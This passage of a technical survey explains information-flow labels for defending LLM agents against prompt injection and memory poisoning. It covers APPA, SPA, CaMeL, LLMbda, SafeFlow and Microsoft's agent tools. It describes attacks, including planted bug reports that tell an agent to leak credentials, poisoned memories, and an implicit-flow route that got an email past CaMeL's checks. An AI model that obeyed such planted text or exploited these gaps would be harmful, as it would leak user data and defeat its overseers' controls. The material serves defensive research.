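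Kravchenko and colleagues call this "settlement" and distinguish it from termination. An agent whose context has reached the highest label can keep opening web pages forever without changing that label. The limit applies to the loss of permissions and doesn't determine when the agent stops.

A monitor also cannot assume that a label is final after several steps without a change, unless the label is already at the top of the lattice and cannot rise further. In a static analysis, one pass without a change proves that no later pass will change anything, because every pass applies the same equations. During a run, however, the agent may read ten trusted database records that leave the label unchanged, and then a web page that raises it.

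### The support agent as a trace

The support agent from the earlier sections rewrites `plan` from `notes`, `notes` from `summary` and `summary` from the web page, each in a fresh context. A monitor assigns these labels as the fields change:

| After turn | `plan` | `notes` | `summary` |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | T | T | T |
| 1 | T | T | U |
| 2 | T | U | U |
| 3 | U | U | U |

The rows match the first passes of the static analysis, but the monitor applies each row only to the turn it describes. The static analysis applies only its final row, and applies it to every turn, so it forbids all refunds. The monitor allows refunds on turns 1 and 2, when no text from the page can have reached `plan`, and blocks them from turn 3 onwards.

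If both methods use the same transfer functions and starting labels, the monitor's labels never exceed the static ones. Write B for the effect of one turn on the table of labels, Γ for the starting table and X for the static solution, so that X = Γ ⊔ B(X). Let Mₖ be the monitor's table after k turns. At the start M₀ = Γ, which is no higher than X. If Mₖ ⊑ X, then because B is monotone,

Mₖ₊₁ = B(Mₖ) ⊑ B(X) ⊑ X.

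The same holds after every later turn. The argument also depends on the sources behaving as assumed, so a page treated as trusted in the analysis must not turn out to be untrusted during the run.

A monitor will therefore never block a sink that the static analysis has approved, provided that whenever the policy allows a label, it also allows every lower one. A developer could run the analysis first and keep run-time checks only for the sinks it rejects. If the shop relies on the monitor alone, it won't find out that the agent can't issue a refund on turn 3 until the agent gets there, perhaps with half the customer's request already done.

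The condition about using the same rules is a real restriction. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (Vassena, Russo and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier comparisons of the two methods. Monitors accept more programs than static analyses do when each variable has one fixed label. Russo and Sabelfeld showed in 2010 that when labels can change as the program runs, each method accepts some programs the other rejects. The loop above misses influence through branches, and monitors that also guard against it need extra rules about the branch a run did not take.

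Fresh contexts are what delay the taint by two turns. Suppose the shop simplifies the program and runs all three steps in one continuing conversation. On turn 1 the model writes `plan` and `notes` before the page arrives, so both are trusted. Then the page enters the conversation, and `summary` is untrusted. The next query is the one that writes `plan` on turn 2. The page is now in its context, so `plan` is untrusted a full turn earlier than before:

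| Turn | `plan`, static analysis | `plan`, monitor with fresh contexts | `plan`, monitor with one shared context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | T | T |
| 2 | U | T | U |
| 3 | U | U | U |

The monitor's U on turn 2 is correct because, in the shared conversation, an instruction hidden in the page could influence the plan on that turn. Fresh contexts prevent this.

### Checking the label a call would produce

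Costa and colleagues' loop checks the labels on a call before it joins in the labels of what the tool reads. That order works when one tool reads and another sends, but some tools do both. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of `share_legal_packet`, from a test suite of corporate tasks they call Bench-Corp. It reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single call.

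Before the call, the context contains nothing confidential, so a check on the current label allows the email. The monitor then raises the label to reflect the ledger, but the email has already been sent. A policy written for this tool could forbid the call, but a general rule based on the labels of the call and its arguments could not.

APPA requires each tool to declare the label its result will contribute. If L is the current label and d the declared contribution, APPA checks the policy against L ⊔ d, the label the context would have after the call. For the legal packet, d restricts the readers to those allowed to see the ledger. The outside recipient is not among them, so APPA blocks the call before the tool reads or sends anything. Kravchenko and colleagues conclude that tools that read and release data in one step need this kind of check before they run.

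A trust check on a tool call needs to cover the data the tool will read. For example, a tool might take the address of an online invoice, read the account number there and pay that account. If the user typed the address, everything in the call is trusted, but a stranger may control the account number. A check on L, the label before the call, would therefore allow the payment. The check has to use L ⊔ d, where d is the label of the invoice, to block it.

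A call can satisfy the policy and still raise the context label, which may block later actions. Before APPA runs such a call, the agent must explicitly accept the new restriction, so the loss of permissions doesn't come as a surprise several calls later.

The prospective check relies on the tool's declaration, which may be wrong. For example, a search tool declared to return company documents might return a web page. APPA therefore also checks the actual result before adding it to the context. This second check can protect later decisions, but it can't undo an action the tool has already taken, such as sending an email. If the declaration for `share_legal_packet` had omitted the ledger, the first check would have passed, and the second would have run only after the packet was sent. A false declaration makes the first check unreliable, just as an undeclared input makes a static analysis unreliable.

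Many existing tools have no declarations, so APPA splits the context label into an established part, which follows the usual join, and a set of sources whose labels are still unknown. When a result from an undeclared tool enters the context, APPA adds its source to that set without guessing a label or blocking anything yet. APPA determines a missing label only when a sink needs it, by calling registered code called a cast.

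A cast can't make the established label less restrictive, because APPA joins the new label with the existing one. Each cast also has a fixed limit on how permissive a label it may return, so an inaccurate classifier can't mark everything as trusted. If no cast applies, the check fails. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that any check passing under this scheme would also pass if every tool had a full declaration, as long as the casts never return a label that is too permissive. Waiting helps because an agent that never reaches a sensitive sink never has to resolve the unknown sources.

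### One label per context or one per value

The basic planner's single label is an old idea. LIO, a Haskell library, keeps one "current label" for a whole running computation. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, by Buiras, Stefan and Russo, gives its rules. To read data labeled l, a computation with current label c must raise its label to c ⊔ l, so the label "floats" above everything the computation has read. The computation may then write only to places whose label is at least as high as its current label. LIO took this approach from research operating systems, which put one label on an entire process.

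Buiras and colleagues illustrate the drawback with the number 42. Once a computation has read a secret, LIO prevents it from sending even this constant to a public channel, although the constant doesn't depend on the secret. A system that labels every value separately would still label 42 as public.

LIO has two remedies. A program can hold a value in a sealed wrapper with its own label, and the current label rises only if the program opens the wrapper. A program can also use an operation called `toLabeled` to run a piece of work separately, after choosing a label for the result. The current label can rise during the work, but it must end no higher than the chosen label. `toLabeled` then seals the result with the chosen label and restores the current label to its earlier value.

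Vassena and colleagues prove that using one label per context need not be less permissive than using one per value, contrary to what researchers had believed for decades. They define two small programming languages, one with each kind of monitor, and translate programs from each language into the other.

The translation from value labels to context labels puts every expression inside its own `toLabeled` block. Within the block, the current label rises to the label that the value-level monitor would have given the result. In Vassena and colleagues' version of `toLabeled`, the block wraps the result with the current label at the end of the block, so the program doesn't choose a label in advance. The block then restores the previous current label for the next expression. The translated program computes the same results with the same labels as the original.

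The reverse translation needs an operation called `taint`, which raises the label under which the following code runs. Without it, the value-level monitor would give some results lower labels than the original program did. This matters because programs in both languages can inspect labels and act on them. The match is slightly looser in this direction because the translated program's result may still have lower labels on its inner parts, which the original program could not inspect.

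Vassena and colleagues checked both translations in Agda, a proof assistant. Their security proofs for value labels were 43% to 74% longer than those for context labels, which supports the common view that the coarser design is easier to get right.

The two monitored versions of the support agent are a small example of this result. With one floating label and no blocks, reading the page on turn 1 raises the label for everything that follows, just as in the shared conversation. If each of the three steps runs in its own `toLabeled` block, which isolates the step as a fresh context would, the page affects only the sealed summary, and `plan` stays trusted through turn 2.

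The equivalence depends on being able to divide the work, and a single model query can't be divided. Under the default rule, the response's label is the join of all the labels in the context, however finely the monitor labeled the individual messages. Costa and colleagues let a tool label each field of its result separately, such as the subject and body of an email. The basic planner gains nothing from this because it adds all the fields to the conversation and joins their labels. Separate labels become useful when the planner keeps some values out of the context and passes them from tool to tool unread, as a later section explains.

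### Microsoft's releases in 2026

Microsoft now offers monitors of this kind as an experimental feature in two products, Agent Framework (its library for building agents) and GitHub Copilot CLI. Microsoft's May 2026 announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, explains the Agent Framework version. Before each tool call, the library compares the tool's conditions with the context label Cₙ, which is the most restrictive combination of the labels on everything the model has read in the run. Cₙ has one part for trust and one for secrecy.

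The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. An attacker files a public report containing an instruction to read a file of passwords and keys and post it as a comment. Reading the report makes the context untrusted and public. If the model follows the instruction and requests the file, the library allows the read and labels the file trusted and private. The context then becomes private but stays untrusted, because joining in a trusted file can't make an untrusted context trusted again.

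The model then tries to post the comment. The comment tool accepts only public content, so the library blocks the call or asks a person to approve it. If the report had instead contained an instruction to overwrite a file, the library would have refused because the file-writing tool does not accept an untrusted context. Neither check depends on the model recognizing the attack. A secrecy rule like the comment tool's limits what the agent can disclose but, as Costa and colleagues point out, doesn't by itself stop an attacker from steering the agent.

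A developer has to label the sources and may forget one. According to the May announcement, the library treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. In Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework, output from an unlabeled tool is untrusted by default. The untrusted default is safer because a forgotten label causes over-tainting, whereas under the trusted default it lets a stranger's text reach a sink unchecked. The documentation also describes a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so a developer can look for false alarms before turning enforcement on.

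In Copilot CLI, the labels come from GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Microsoft reports that the server marks content from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. These labels can stop an attack that researchers demonstrated about a year earlier, in which a message in a public repository got a coding agent to publish material from a private one. Once the agent has read both the message and the private material, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy forbids it to post in public. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish without interruption. However, the labels are coarse, so text that an employee copies from the web into a private repository is labeled trusted.

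When Microsoft described the feature, Copilot CLI enforced policies only for selected tools on GitHub's server and did not support other MCP servers. For those, Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between the agent and the server and adds the labels. For each tool, the developer must specify the structure of the output, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. One sample policy, for posting to a Teams channel, allows the message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel already has permission to read the content, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person.

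The May announcement lists the join's behavior as a limitation of the feature. Once an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages and labels that decay when the program condenses a long conversation. But under the join rule, a summary inherits the label of the text it summarizes, so condensing the conversation would not by itself justify a lower label.

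## Memory, shared stores and several agents

An agent with memory that persists between sessions runs in a second, slower loop. Each pass through this loop is a whole session, which loads what earlier sessions saved and saves something for later ones.

Suppose the memory has a single label. Let Mₖ be that label after session k, and let Wₖ be the join of the labels on everything the session reads from elsewhere, such as the user's messages and tool results. The session loads the memory, so its context ends up at Mₖ₋₁ ⊔ Wₖ. If the program keeps one label per session, everything the session saves gets that label too:

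Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁ ⊔ (Mₖ₋₁ ⊔ Wₖ) = Mₖ₋₁ ⊔ Wₖ

This is the equation for a growing conversation, with sessions in place of tool results. The least fixed point therefore has the same form, M₀ ⊔ W, where W covers everything any session might read. During a run the label climbs towards that value and never comes down. Here is a week at the shop:

| Session | Reads besides the memory | Memory before | Memory after |
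|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | staff instructions (T) | T | T |
| Tuesday | a web page (U) | T | U |
| Wednesday | staff instructions (T) | U | U |
| Thursday | staff instructions (T) | U | U |

On Wednesday only staff talk to the agent, yet it can't issue a refund. The block is justified because Tuesday's session may have saved a sentence planted through the web page. But the label from that one page carries over to every later session that loads the memory. Condensing the memory doesn't lower its label, just as condensing a conversation doesn't. The label falls only if a session replaces the memory without loading it.

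Labeling each entry separately works better, at least during a run, because a search step usually inserts only a few entries into the prompt and a monitor can join the labels of just those. A static analysis gains little from this, because it has to assume that the search may return any entry. If entries never change once written, each can depend only on older ones, so the graph of entries has no cycles even though the agent's program does. A monitor can therefore label each entry once, as the agent writes it.

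### Stored labels in SPA

In SPA, Girrens and Wang keep the stored text away from the planning model. This model runs once per query, before any tool runs, and writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display something, branch, and loop. The quarantined model reads untrusted data but cannot call tools.

After a successful query, SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a description. The description gives the format of the data, the planner's notes on what the step was for and what its result means, and the query that produced the result. Later planners see only the descriptions. The planner writes its notes before the tool runs, so they contain nothing from the tool's output. The planner's context therefore stays trusted from one query to the next, which breaks the loop in the table above.

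The values still circulate, and their labels go with them. At the start of each query, the checker loads the stored labels and then goes through the plan in program order. For a step s that uses the variables x₁ to xₙ, it computes the input label

λ_eff(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

where λ(x) is the label of x. The label pc starts as the label of the user's query and rises inside branches and loops, to cover the data that decided whether the step would run. Girrens and Wang rank trusted data above untrusted data, so their formula takes a greatest lower bound for the integrity half of each label. In the order used here, both halves take the join.

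The rules for the main steps are then short:

```
retrieve            x := stored label ⊔ pc
quarantined model   x := λ_eff
tool f              require λ_eff ⊑ highest label f accepts
                    x := λ_eff ⊔ label of f's own sources
```

Suppose the user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice, and on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". Tuesday's plan retrieves the invoice, which has the stored label U, and passes its account number to a payment tool that accepts only T. The query is trusted, so pc is T and λ_eff is T ⊔ U = U. The checker rejects the plan before any tool runs. It returns no reason to the planner and allows no second attempt, because an attacker could use repeated attempts to find a plan that passes. It would also reject the plan if the invoice were genuine.

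SPA combines the two methods from the earlier sections. It analyzes each query statically, and between queries the store works like a monitor, recording labels only for results that exist. Each stored result gets a fresh reference and keeps its label, so no iteration is needed.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking settings. AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so they also built AgentDojo-MQ, which splits every task into two to five queries that reuse earlier results. The attacker plants instructions in tool outputs and knows which tools the target task requires.

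| Benchmark | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The checks nearly halved the number of completed tasks. On AgentDojo-MQ, they stopped about 45% of runs, mostly because a plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input. Hiding the stored values did much less harm. When a later query needed a result that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved that result 95.4% of the time with the checks off and 89.9% with them on.

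The figures provide less evidence about protection, because almost no attack succeeded even without the checks. On AgentDojo, four attacks succeeded without them, all through a quarantined model in one banking task. These attacks caused three unauthorized transfers and a password change, and the checks blocked all four. Attacks that lie dormant between queries remain largely untested. In a control run that showed the stored values to later planners, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, and Girrens and Wang call this kind of attack a weak test of the delayed route.

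### Several labels for one memory

SPA labels whole results, while *AgentKernel*, a design for an operating system for agents, labels single facts extracted from a conversation. Its example is a session containing a user's preference (trusted, public), a private email (trusted, secret) and an extract from a web page (untrusted, public). If the whole session had one label, it would be the join of these three, (untrusted, secret), and the agent could hardly use anything it remembered.

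The design instead splits the conversation into segments with known sources and extracts candidate memories. For each candidate, it finds the segments that support it, then searches for the lowest label whose sources are enough to keep the memory valid, within a set tolerance for lost usefulness. The preference can then stay trusted and public even though a web page appeared in the same session.

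The search can end with more than one answer. Suppose both the email and the web page give Friday as the delivery date. The email alone supports the date with the label (trusted, secret), and the web page alone supports it with (untrusted, public). Neither label is below the other, since the first is more trusted and the second is less secret. Their join, (untrusted, secret), would combine the worse half of each, so *AgentKernel* keeps both labels. The agent could rely on the email when deciding a refund and on the web page when answering a stranger. Combining two such memories would require joining every label of one with every label of the other and keeping the lowest results, so the sets of labels may grow.

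This precision makes the labels unsound, because an attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between two segments. The system then attributes untrusted words to a trusted source and gives the memory too low a label. A single label per session avoids this risk. *AgentKernel* accepts it and relies on separate limits on what each tool may do as a backstop. Those limits can stop a tool from accessing a forbidden file, but they don't prevent a permitted refund that is based on a planted fact.

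Even if the segments are right, the label can miss a source that influenced what was saved without supporting it. The web page might lead the model to save one true preference and leave out another. The user's own words fully support the saved sentence, but the page helped to choose it. How often this happens is unknown, because *AgentKernel* leaves the accuracy of its labels under attack to future measurement. It also leaves the speed of the search on large stores to be measured later.

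### Recording where a memory came from

*MemLineage* records the links between memories as the agent writes them. Each entry carries its writer's signature, fingerprints of the original data and of the context at the time of writing, a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a list of parents. The parents are the entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the parent influenced the new entry. The level of a new entry c is

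trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. Higher levels are less safe, so the maximum is a join. If every link has weight 1 and τ is lower, the formula becomes the default rule for model calls, applied to memories.

*MemLineage* proves that if every link on a path from an untrusted entry exceeds the threshold, the entry at the end of the path is untrusted. The proof works link by link, because an untrusted parent with a strong link contributes at least its own level to the maximum. The condition matters because weights may fade with repeated summarizing. In one scripted test, the first link weighs 0.9 and each later one weighs 0.7 times the link before it, so the fifth weighs about 0.22. With τ = 0.3, the untrusted label remains for three steps and is gone by the fifth. An entry with no strong parent counts as trusted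 by default, so the label drops directly to the bottom level. A later section covers how to estimate the weights.

Signatures alone don't solve the problem, because when an agent summarizes a hostile page and saves the summary, the signature on the summary is genuine. In scripted versions of three memory attacks, all three worked without a defense, two worked against signatures, and none worked against *MemLineage* with all weights at 1. These tests show that the mechanism follows its rules, but they don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. In a small trial with live models, one session summarized an outside document and a later session recalled only the summary. Without a defense, GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 runs. With the lineage check, no forbidden call went through.

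The scheme fails if the link from a memory entry to its untrusted parent is missing. When the test agent wrote a derived entry without declaring its untrusted parent, and no recorded search preceded the write, the forbidden action went through. Refusing every sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent prevents this, but it also blocks legitimate reminders that the user saved directly.

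### Deleting a poisoned note

Lineage also matters when someone finds a bad memory and removes it. Suppose the shop's agent has two notes, a returns policy typed by staff and a false claim from a web page that a certain customer is owed a refund. It has written a profile of the customer from both notes and saved it in a separate file. A member of staff then deletes the false note:

| Moment | Label of the notes | Label of the profile |
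|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | U | U |
| After the deletion | T | U |
| After the agent rebuilds the profile from the remaining note | T | T |

The notes' label is the join of the labels on everything now in the store, so it falls as soon as the false note is gone. But the profile still contains text that the model wrote with that note in its context, so the profile's label has to stay at U until that text changes.

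A program could easily get this wrong by recomputing the profile's label from its equation, profile = notes. After the deletion the equation gives T, although the profile may still contain the refund promise. That label is correct only for a profile written from the current notes, and the profile has not been rewritten since the deletion.

Feedback makes the cleanup harder. If the agent had copied the claim from the profile into a new note, deleting the original would leave both files untrusted, and rebuilding either from the other would bring the claim back. The agent has to discard or rebuild all the descendants together, and rebuild only from texts with no untrusted ancestor.

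Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured how much information survives when a record is deleted from an agent's memory. They gave an agent a made-up secret, let the program build a summary of its memory, and deleted the original record. A single direct question then recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about two thirds of cases, and never from matched agents that had not seen it. The summaries were the original records joined word for word, so the result is better evidence that a secret can survive in a summary than of how often this happens in practice. In a separate test, where only the parts of the secret and a public rule for assembling them remained, three models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases. A planted instruction could survive deletion in the same way.

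When Saleh and colleagues removed or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted record, recovery fell to zero in the tested settings. They had complete records of those sources, which a working system may lack. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that a fact may also remain in logs, cached prompts and shared memories, and that systems that condense memories into lossy summaries have already destroyed the links to their sources that a deletion would need to follow.

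*MemTX* (2026) applies such a cascade to several kinds of data. When someone withdraws a record, the program revokes the beliefs derived from it and quarantines the derived summaries until it can rebuild them from surviving sources. For tool actions, it logs an obligation to compensate if the action is reversible and otherwise records the effect as irreversible, but it doesn't undo the action itself. In the paper's running example, withdrawing a false belief about refund eligibility quarantines the customer's profile and flags any refund already paid. Like the checks above, the program can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded.

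Deleting a source does not always require deleting everything derived from it. *Stashbird* (2026) stores, for each relation in memory, the set of conversations that support it. Deleting a conversation removes it from these sets, and a relation is deleted only when its set is empty. This works for a fact that two conversations establish independently, but it would be unsafe for a summary that blends them, because removing one conversation from the set would leave its words in the summary. Stashbird therefore withholds affected summaries from searches until it has regenerated them.

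The distinction predates language models. *MemShift* (2026) recalls truth maintenance systems, which withdraw a belief when its justification fails. De Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it rests on. A belief can have several such sets, much as a memory in *AgentKernel* can have several lowest labels.

### Two agents that message each other

Let agent A answer customers and read the web, while agent B issues refunds and reads the staff database. Each keeps its whole conversation, and each sends messages to the other. With sets of sources as labels, the equations are

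```
A = {web} ∪ B
B = {staff} ∪ A
```

With both sets empty at the start, the first pass gives A = {web} and B = {staff}. The second gives both agents {web, staff}, and the third changes nothing. If the shop's policy bars web content from influencing refunds, B can no longer issue any. If B sent messages to A but never read A's replies, the second equation would be B = {staff} and B could still issue refunds.

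These passes assume both agents update their labels in step. Real agents run at different speeds, so one may work from a label that the other has since raised. Each agent starts with the lowest label and, whenever it applies its rule, joins the result into its current label. For a fixed set of sources, this gives the same final labels as updating in step, provided the rules are monotone, the lattice is finite and every update eventually takes effect.

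Let X be the least solution of the equations. Every label starts at or below its value in X. An agent may compute its next label from old copies of the others' labels, but those copies are also at or below their values in X. The update rule is monotone and leaves X unchanged, so the new label is at or below its value in X too. Therefore, no update schedule can raise a label above the least solution.

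The labels also cannot settle below the least fixed point X. They can rise only a finite number of times, so they eventually stop rising. Every agent then eventually receives the others' final labels and applies its rule to them without raising its own. Let L be the table of final labels, and let F apply all the rules at once. Then F(L) ⊑ L. As in the earlier proof for the least fixed point, applying F repeatedly from the lowest labels stays at or below L and ends at X, so X ⊑ L. Since L ⊑ X as well, L = X. Duplicate and out-of-order messages do not change this result.

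The argument covers only the final labels, not the ones held before then. If A's text reached B before the text's label did, B might pay a refund while its own label was still too low. Each message should therefore carry its label, and B should join that label with its own before the text enters its context.

Monotonicity is essential because without it the final labels can depend on the order in which agents update. Suppose each of two agents opens a web page only while the other's label is trusted. Each agent's rule then gives U when the other has T, and T when the other has U, so an output falls as an input rises. If the first agent updates first, it becomes untrusted and the second stays trusted. If the second updates first, the result is reversed. Both outcomes satisfy the equations.

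### SafeFlow and harmful requests split among agents

In *SafeFlow*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) use labels to address a related danger, that a harmful request may be split into steps that each look harmless. For example, someone might ask a team of agents to read a configuration file, extract an access token and email it out. One agent reads the file, another rewrites the token and a third drafts the email.

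SafeFlow's seven default labels describe risks instead of sources. Two mark protected data (sensitive files and credentials), four mark dangerous actions (sending data outside, running code, running privileged commands and destructive writes), and one marks attempts to override the agents' instructions. The labels travel through a graph of tasks, messages and tool calls:

- Delegating, messaging, rewriting and summarizing copy all current labels to the next node.
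- Retrieving an object adds that object's labels.
- Calling a tool adds the label for what the tool can do.

SafeFlow accumulates labels without blocking anything until an irreversible action is ready. It then holds the action while it checks the whole path, and releases it only if the task needs it, the target is authorized and no forbidden combination of labels appears. In the example, the email step carries both the credential label and the label for sending data outside, so SafeFlow blocks it.

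The algorithm visits each node after its inputs, so the graph must have no cycles. It can handle two agents that answer each other if each message and each later state of an agent gets its own node, as in a record of a run. With only one node per agent, the graph would have a cycle and need the fixed-point iteration.

On 440 harmful workflows from four benchmarks, the share of successful attacks fell from 69.3% without a defense to 12.7% with SafeFlow. The best of three other defenses reduced it to 27.5%. Completion of harmless tasks dropped from about 95% to about 91%. When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels pass between agents, attack success rose to 22.8%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from propagation. Attacks designed to hide or split the evidence succeeded in 21% to 25% of cases.

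The remaining failures are possible partly because a language model supplies some of the evidence. Word patterns and tool metadata help label the original request, but the model also identifies risks in it, plans the subtasks and reconstructs what each step is doing. Propagation and the final check are deterministic, but they depend on those records. If the model misses a credential in the request, later steps may have no label to copy.

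Hostile text can also affect the model that does the labeling. When Dai and colleagues put false claims of authorization into retrieved documents, attack success rose from 12.7% to 15.4%, and the share of risky final actions that still carried their source label fell from 98.3% to 93.8%. Such claims can't change a label based only on where data came from, but that kind of label wouldn't help detect a harmful request from the trusted user.

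## Influence through branches, refusals and retries

Until now, the shop has fixed the number of turns the support agent takes. Suppose the agent instead continues until `summary` reports that the case is settled, while a member of staff still types the plan on every turn:

```
while summary does not say "settled":
    plan    := user
    notes   := model(summary)
    summary := model(page)
```

Whoever controls the page can influence `plan` even though no text from the page enters it. Suppose staff type "wait for the warehouse" on the first turn and "refund the customer" on the second. That person can choose which plan stands at the end by making the summary read "settled" after one turn or after two. This is an implicit flow, meaning influence that passes through which action the program took rather than through copied data. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security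 Analysis*, contrast it with the explicit flow of an ordinary assignment, in which data moves from the right-hand side to the left.

Hunt and Sands' while rule handles this case with the label p, and SPA handles it with pc (short for "program counter"). Both are labels on the control state. The analysis joins the condition's label into the label of every variable that the body assigns, so the equation for `plan` changes from P = T to P = T ⊔ S. The first pass raises `summary`, the second raises `plan` and `notes`, and the third changes nothing, so `plan` is untrusted.

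A static analysis can do this because it covers the whole loop body, including assignments that a particular run never reaches, whereas a monitor observes only the assignments that the run makes.

### The branch a run does not take

A monitor can keep a control label too. Inside a branch, it gives each assigned variable the join of the new value's label and the condition's label. This still leaves a gap, which Fenton described in the 1970s. In the version below, `claim` is an untrusted yes-or-no answer taken from the web page:

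```
1  refund := yes
2  seen   := no
3  if claim = yes then seen := yes
4  if seen = no then refund := no
```

| | If `claim` is yes | If `claim` is no |
|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | `refund` = yes (T), `seen` = no (T) | `refund` = yes (T), `seen` = no (T) |
| After line 3 | `seen` = yes (U) | `seen` = no (T) |
| After line 4 | `refund` = yes (T) | `refund` = no (T) |

In both runs `refund` ends up equal to `claim`, with the label T. When `claim` is yes, the monitor correctly marks `seen` as untrusted, but the program then skips line 4, so there is no assignment to label. When `claim` is no, the program skips line 3 and `seen` stays trusted, so the monitor treats line 4 as a trusted decision. Buiras and colleagues add that if programs can read labels, an attacker doesn't need line 4, because the label on `seen` reveals the value of `claim`.

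CaMeL, a recent agent system introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues), has this gap. A model that never reads untrusted data turns the user's request into a program, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking labels. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tried to make CaMeL send an email only if a secret account balance exceeded a threshold. CaMeL blocked the direct version, in which the email call sits inside the branch, but sent the email when they routed the decision through two variables, as in Fenton's program. An outsider can't directly give CaMeL such a program, because the model that writes the code doesn't read the outsider's text. The example is therefore better evidence that the labels lack a guarantee than that the gap is easy to exploit.

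In an agent loop, the branch not taken is often a tool call that the model didn't make. Suppose Tuesday's session reads a web page and then either saves a note, "refund on hold", or doesn't. The monitor labels the note U if it is saved, but otherwise has nothing to label. If no note was saved, Wednesday's session finds only trusted notes and issues the refund, even though the page may be why the warning is missing.

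### Closing the gap

One remedy is to keep the control label raised after the branch ends. LIO's floating label works this way, and Buiras and colleagues note that it makes implicit flows trivial to handle. Line 3 reads `claim` whichever way the test comes out, so the current label rises to U in both runs, and neither can issue a trusted refund afterwards. The basic planner's single conversation label has the same effect within one conversation. The drawback is over-tainting, as in the earlier example of the number 42.

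The other standard remedy is to forbid the assignment. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule stops a program when code inside a branch is about to change a variable whose label is lower than the control label. If `claim` is yes, the run stops at line 3, and if `claim` is no, it finishes with `refund` = no. A stranger can still control whether the run finishes, but can no longer choose between two trusted answers.

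The rule also stops harmless programs. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, give an example that amounts to replacing line 4 with `seen := no`. Nothing leaks, because the program overwrites `seen` before using it, but the run still stops at line 3. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues (2014) point out in *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* that the program stops even if it never uses the variable again.

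Austin and Flanagan's alternative allows the assignment and marks the variable as partially leaked. The program stops only if the marked variable later determines which code runs, for example in a branch. Every run that finishes under the stricter rule also finishes under this one. A programmer can avoid the remaining stops by raising the variable's label just before the branch, which gives it the same label in both runs.

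Austin and Flanagan also automatically find where to put these upgrades. They run the program, insert an upgrade wherever it would have stopped, and repeat. The process must settle, much as a fixed-point iteration does, because upgrades are only added and the program has finitely many places to put them. Unlike a static analysis, this method covers only the inputs that someone has tried. It would also be of little use for an agent whose model writes a new program for every request.

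A cleverer monitor can't avoid the trade-off altogether. Russo and Sabelfeld prove that no sound monitor that looks only at the executed path can accept every program that Hunt and Sands' static analysis accepts. Fenton's program shows why. Add a fifth line that passes `refund` to a sink requiring T, and consider a monitor that does accept all those programs:

- When `claim` is no, the program skips the body of line 3. The monitor can't distinguish this run from a run of a program whose line 3 does nothing. The static analysis accepts that program, so the monitor must let the run finish, and the sink receives "no".
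- When `claim` is yes, the program skips the body of line 4. The static analysis also accepts the program whose line 4 does nothing, so the monitor must let this run finish as well, and the sink receives "yes".

The monitor has therefore let the sink receive a copy of `claim`.

This result does not apply to a hybrid monitor, which examines the code of both branches and raises the label of every variable that either could assign. Russo and Sabelfeld show that such monitors can be sound and still accept more programs than the static analysis. The method is harder to apply to a choice the model makes, because the branches not taken include every other tool call the model could have requested. A hybrid monitor would have to raise the label of every variable that any available tool may write.

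### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues apply the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to conversations in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If l is the conversation's label, the two operations that drive the agent loop work as follows:

```
send e     compute e; let n be the join of all labels inside the result
           require pc ⊑ l
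           append the result to the conversation
           l := l ⊔ n

receive    require pc ⊑ l
           draw a reply from the model, given the conversation
           append the reply to the conversation
           run the reply as code, with pc := l
```

The last line of `receive` extends the default rule for model calls. The reply may be a program, and LLMbda runs it with the conversation's label as the control label, so anything the program computes or writes has a label of at least l. This holds for any code, so the security proof needs no assumption about what a hijacked model might write.

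The condition pc ⊑ l prevents Fenton's leak from passing through the conversation. Suppose a program tells the model "the refund is no", then sends "the refund is yes" only if `claim` is yes, and then asks the model what the refund is. The shop wrote both messages, and the conversation is trusted. But inside the branch pc is U while l is T, so LLMbda stops the run at the second message. If it raised l to U instead, the conversation would be untrusted in one run and trusted in the other, just as `seen` was.

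LLMbda programs guard sinks by testing labels, so the result of a test needs a label too. When a program tests whether a value's label is at or below k, the result gets the label pc ⊔ k. An observer who may see that result may also see any data labeled k or lower. Data hidden from this observer therefore has a label that is not at or below k, so the result is "no" whatever the hidden data contains.

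### What the theorem guarantees

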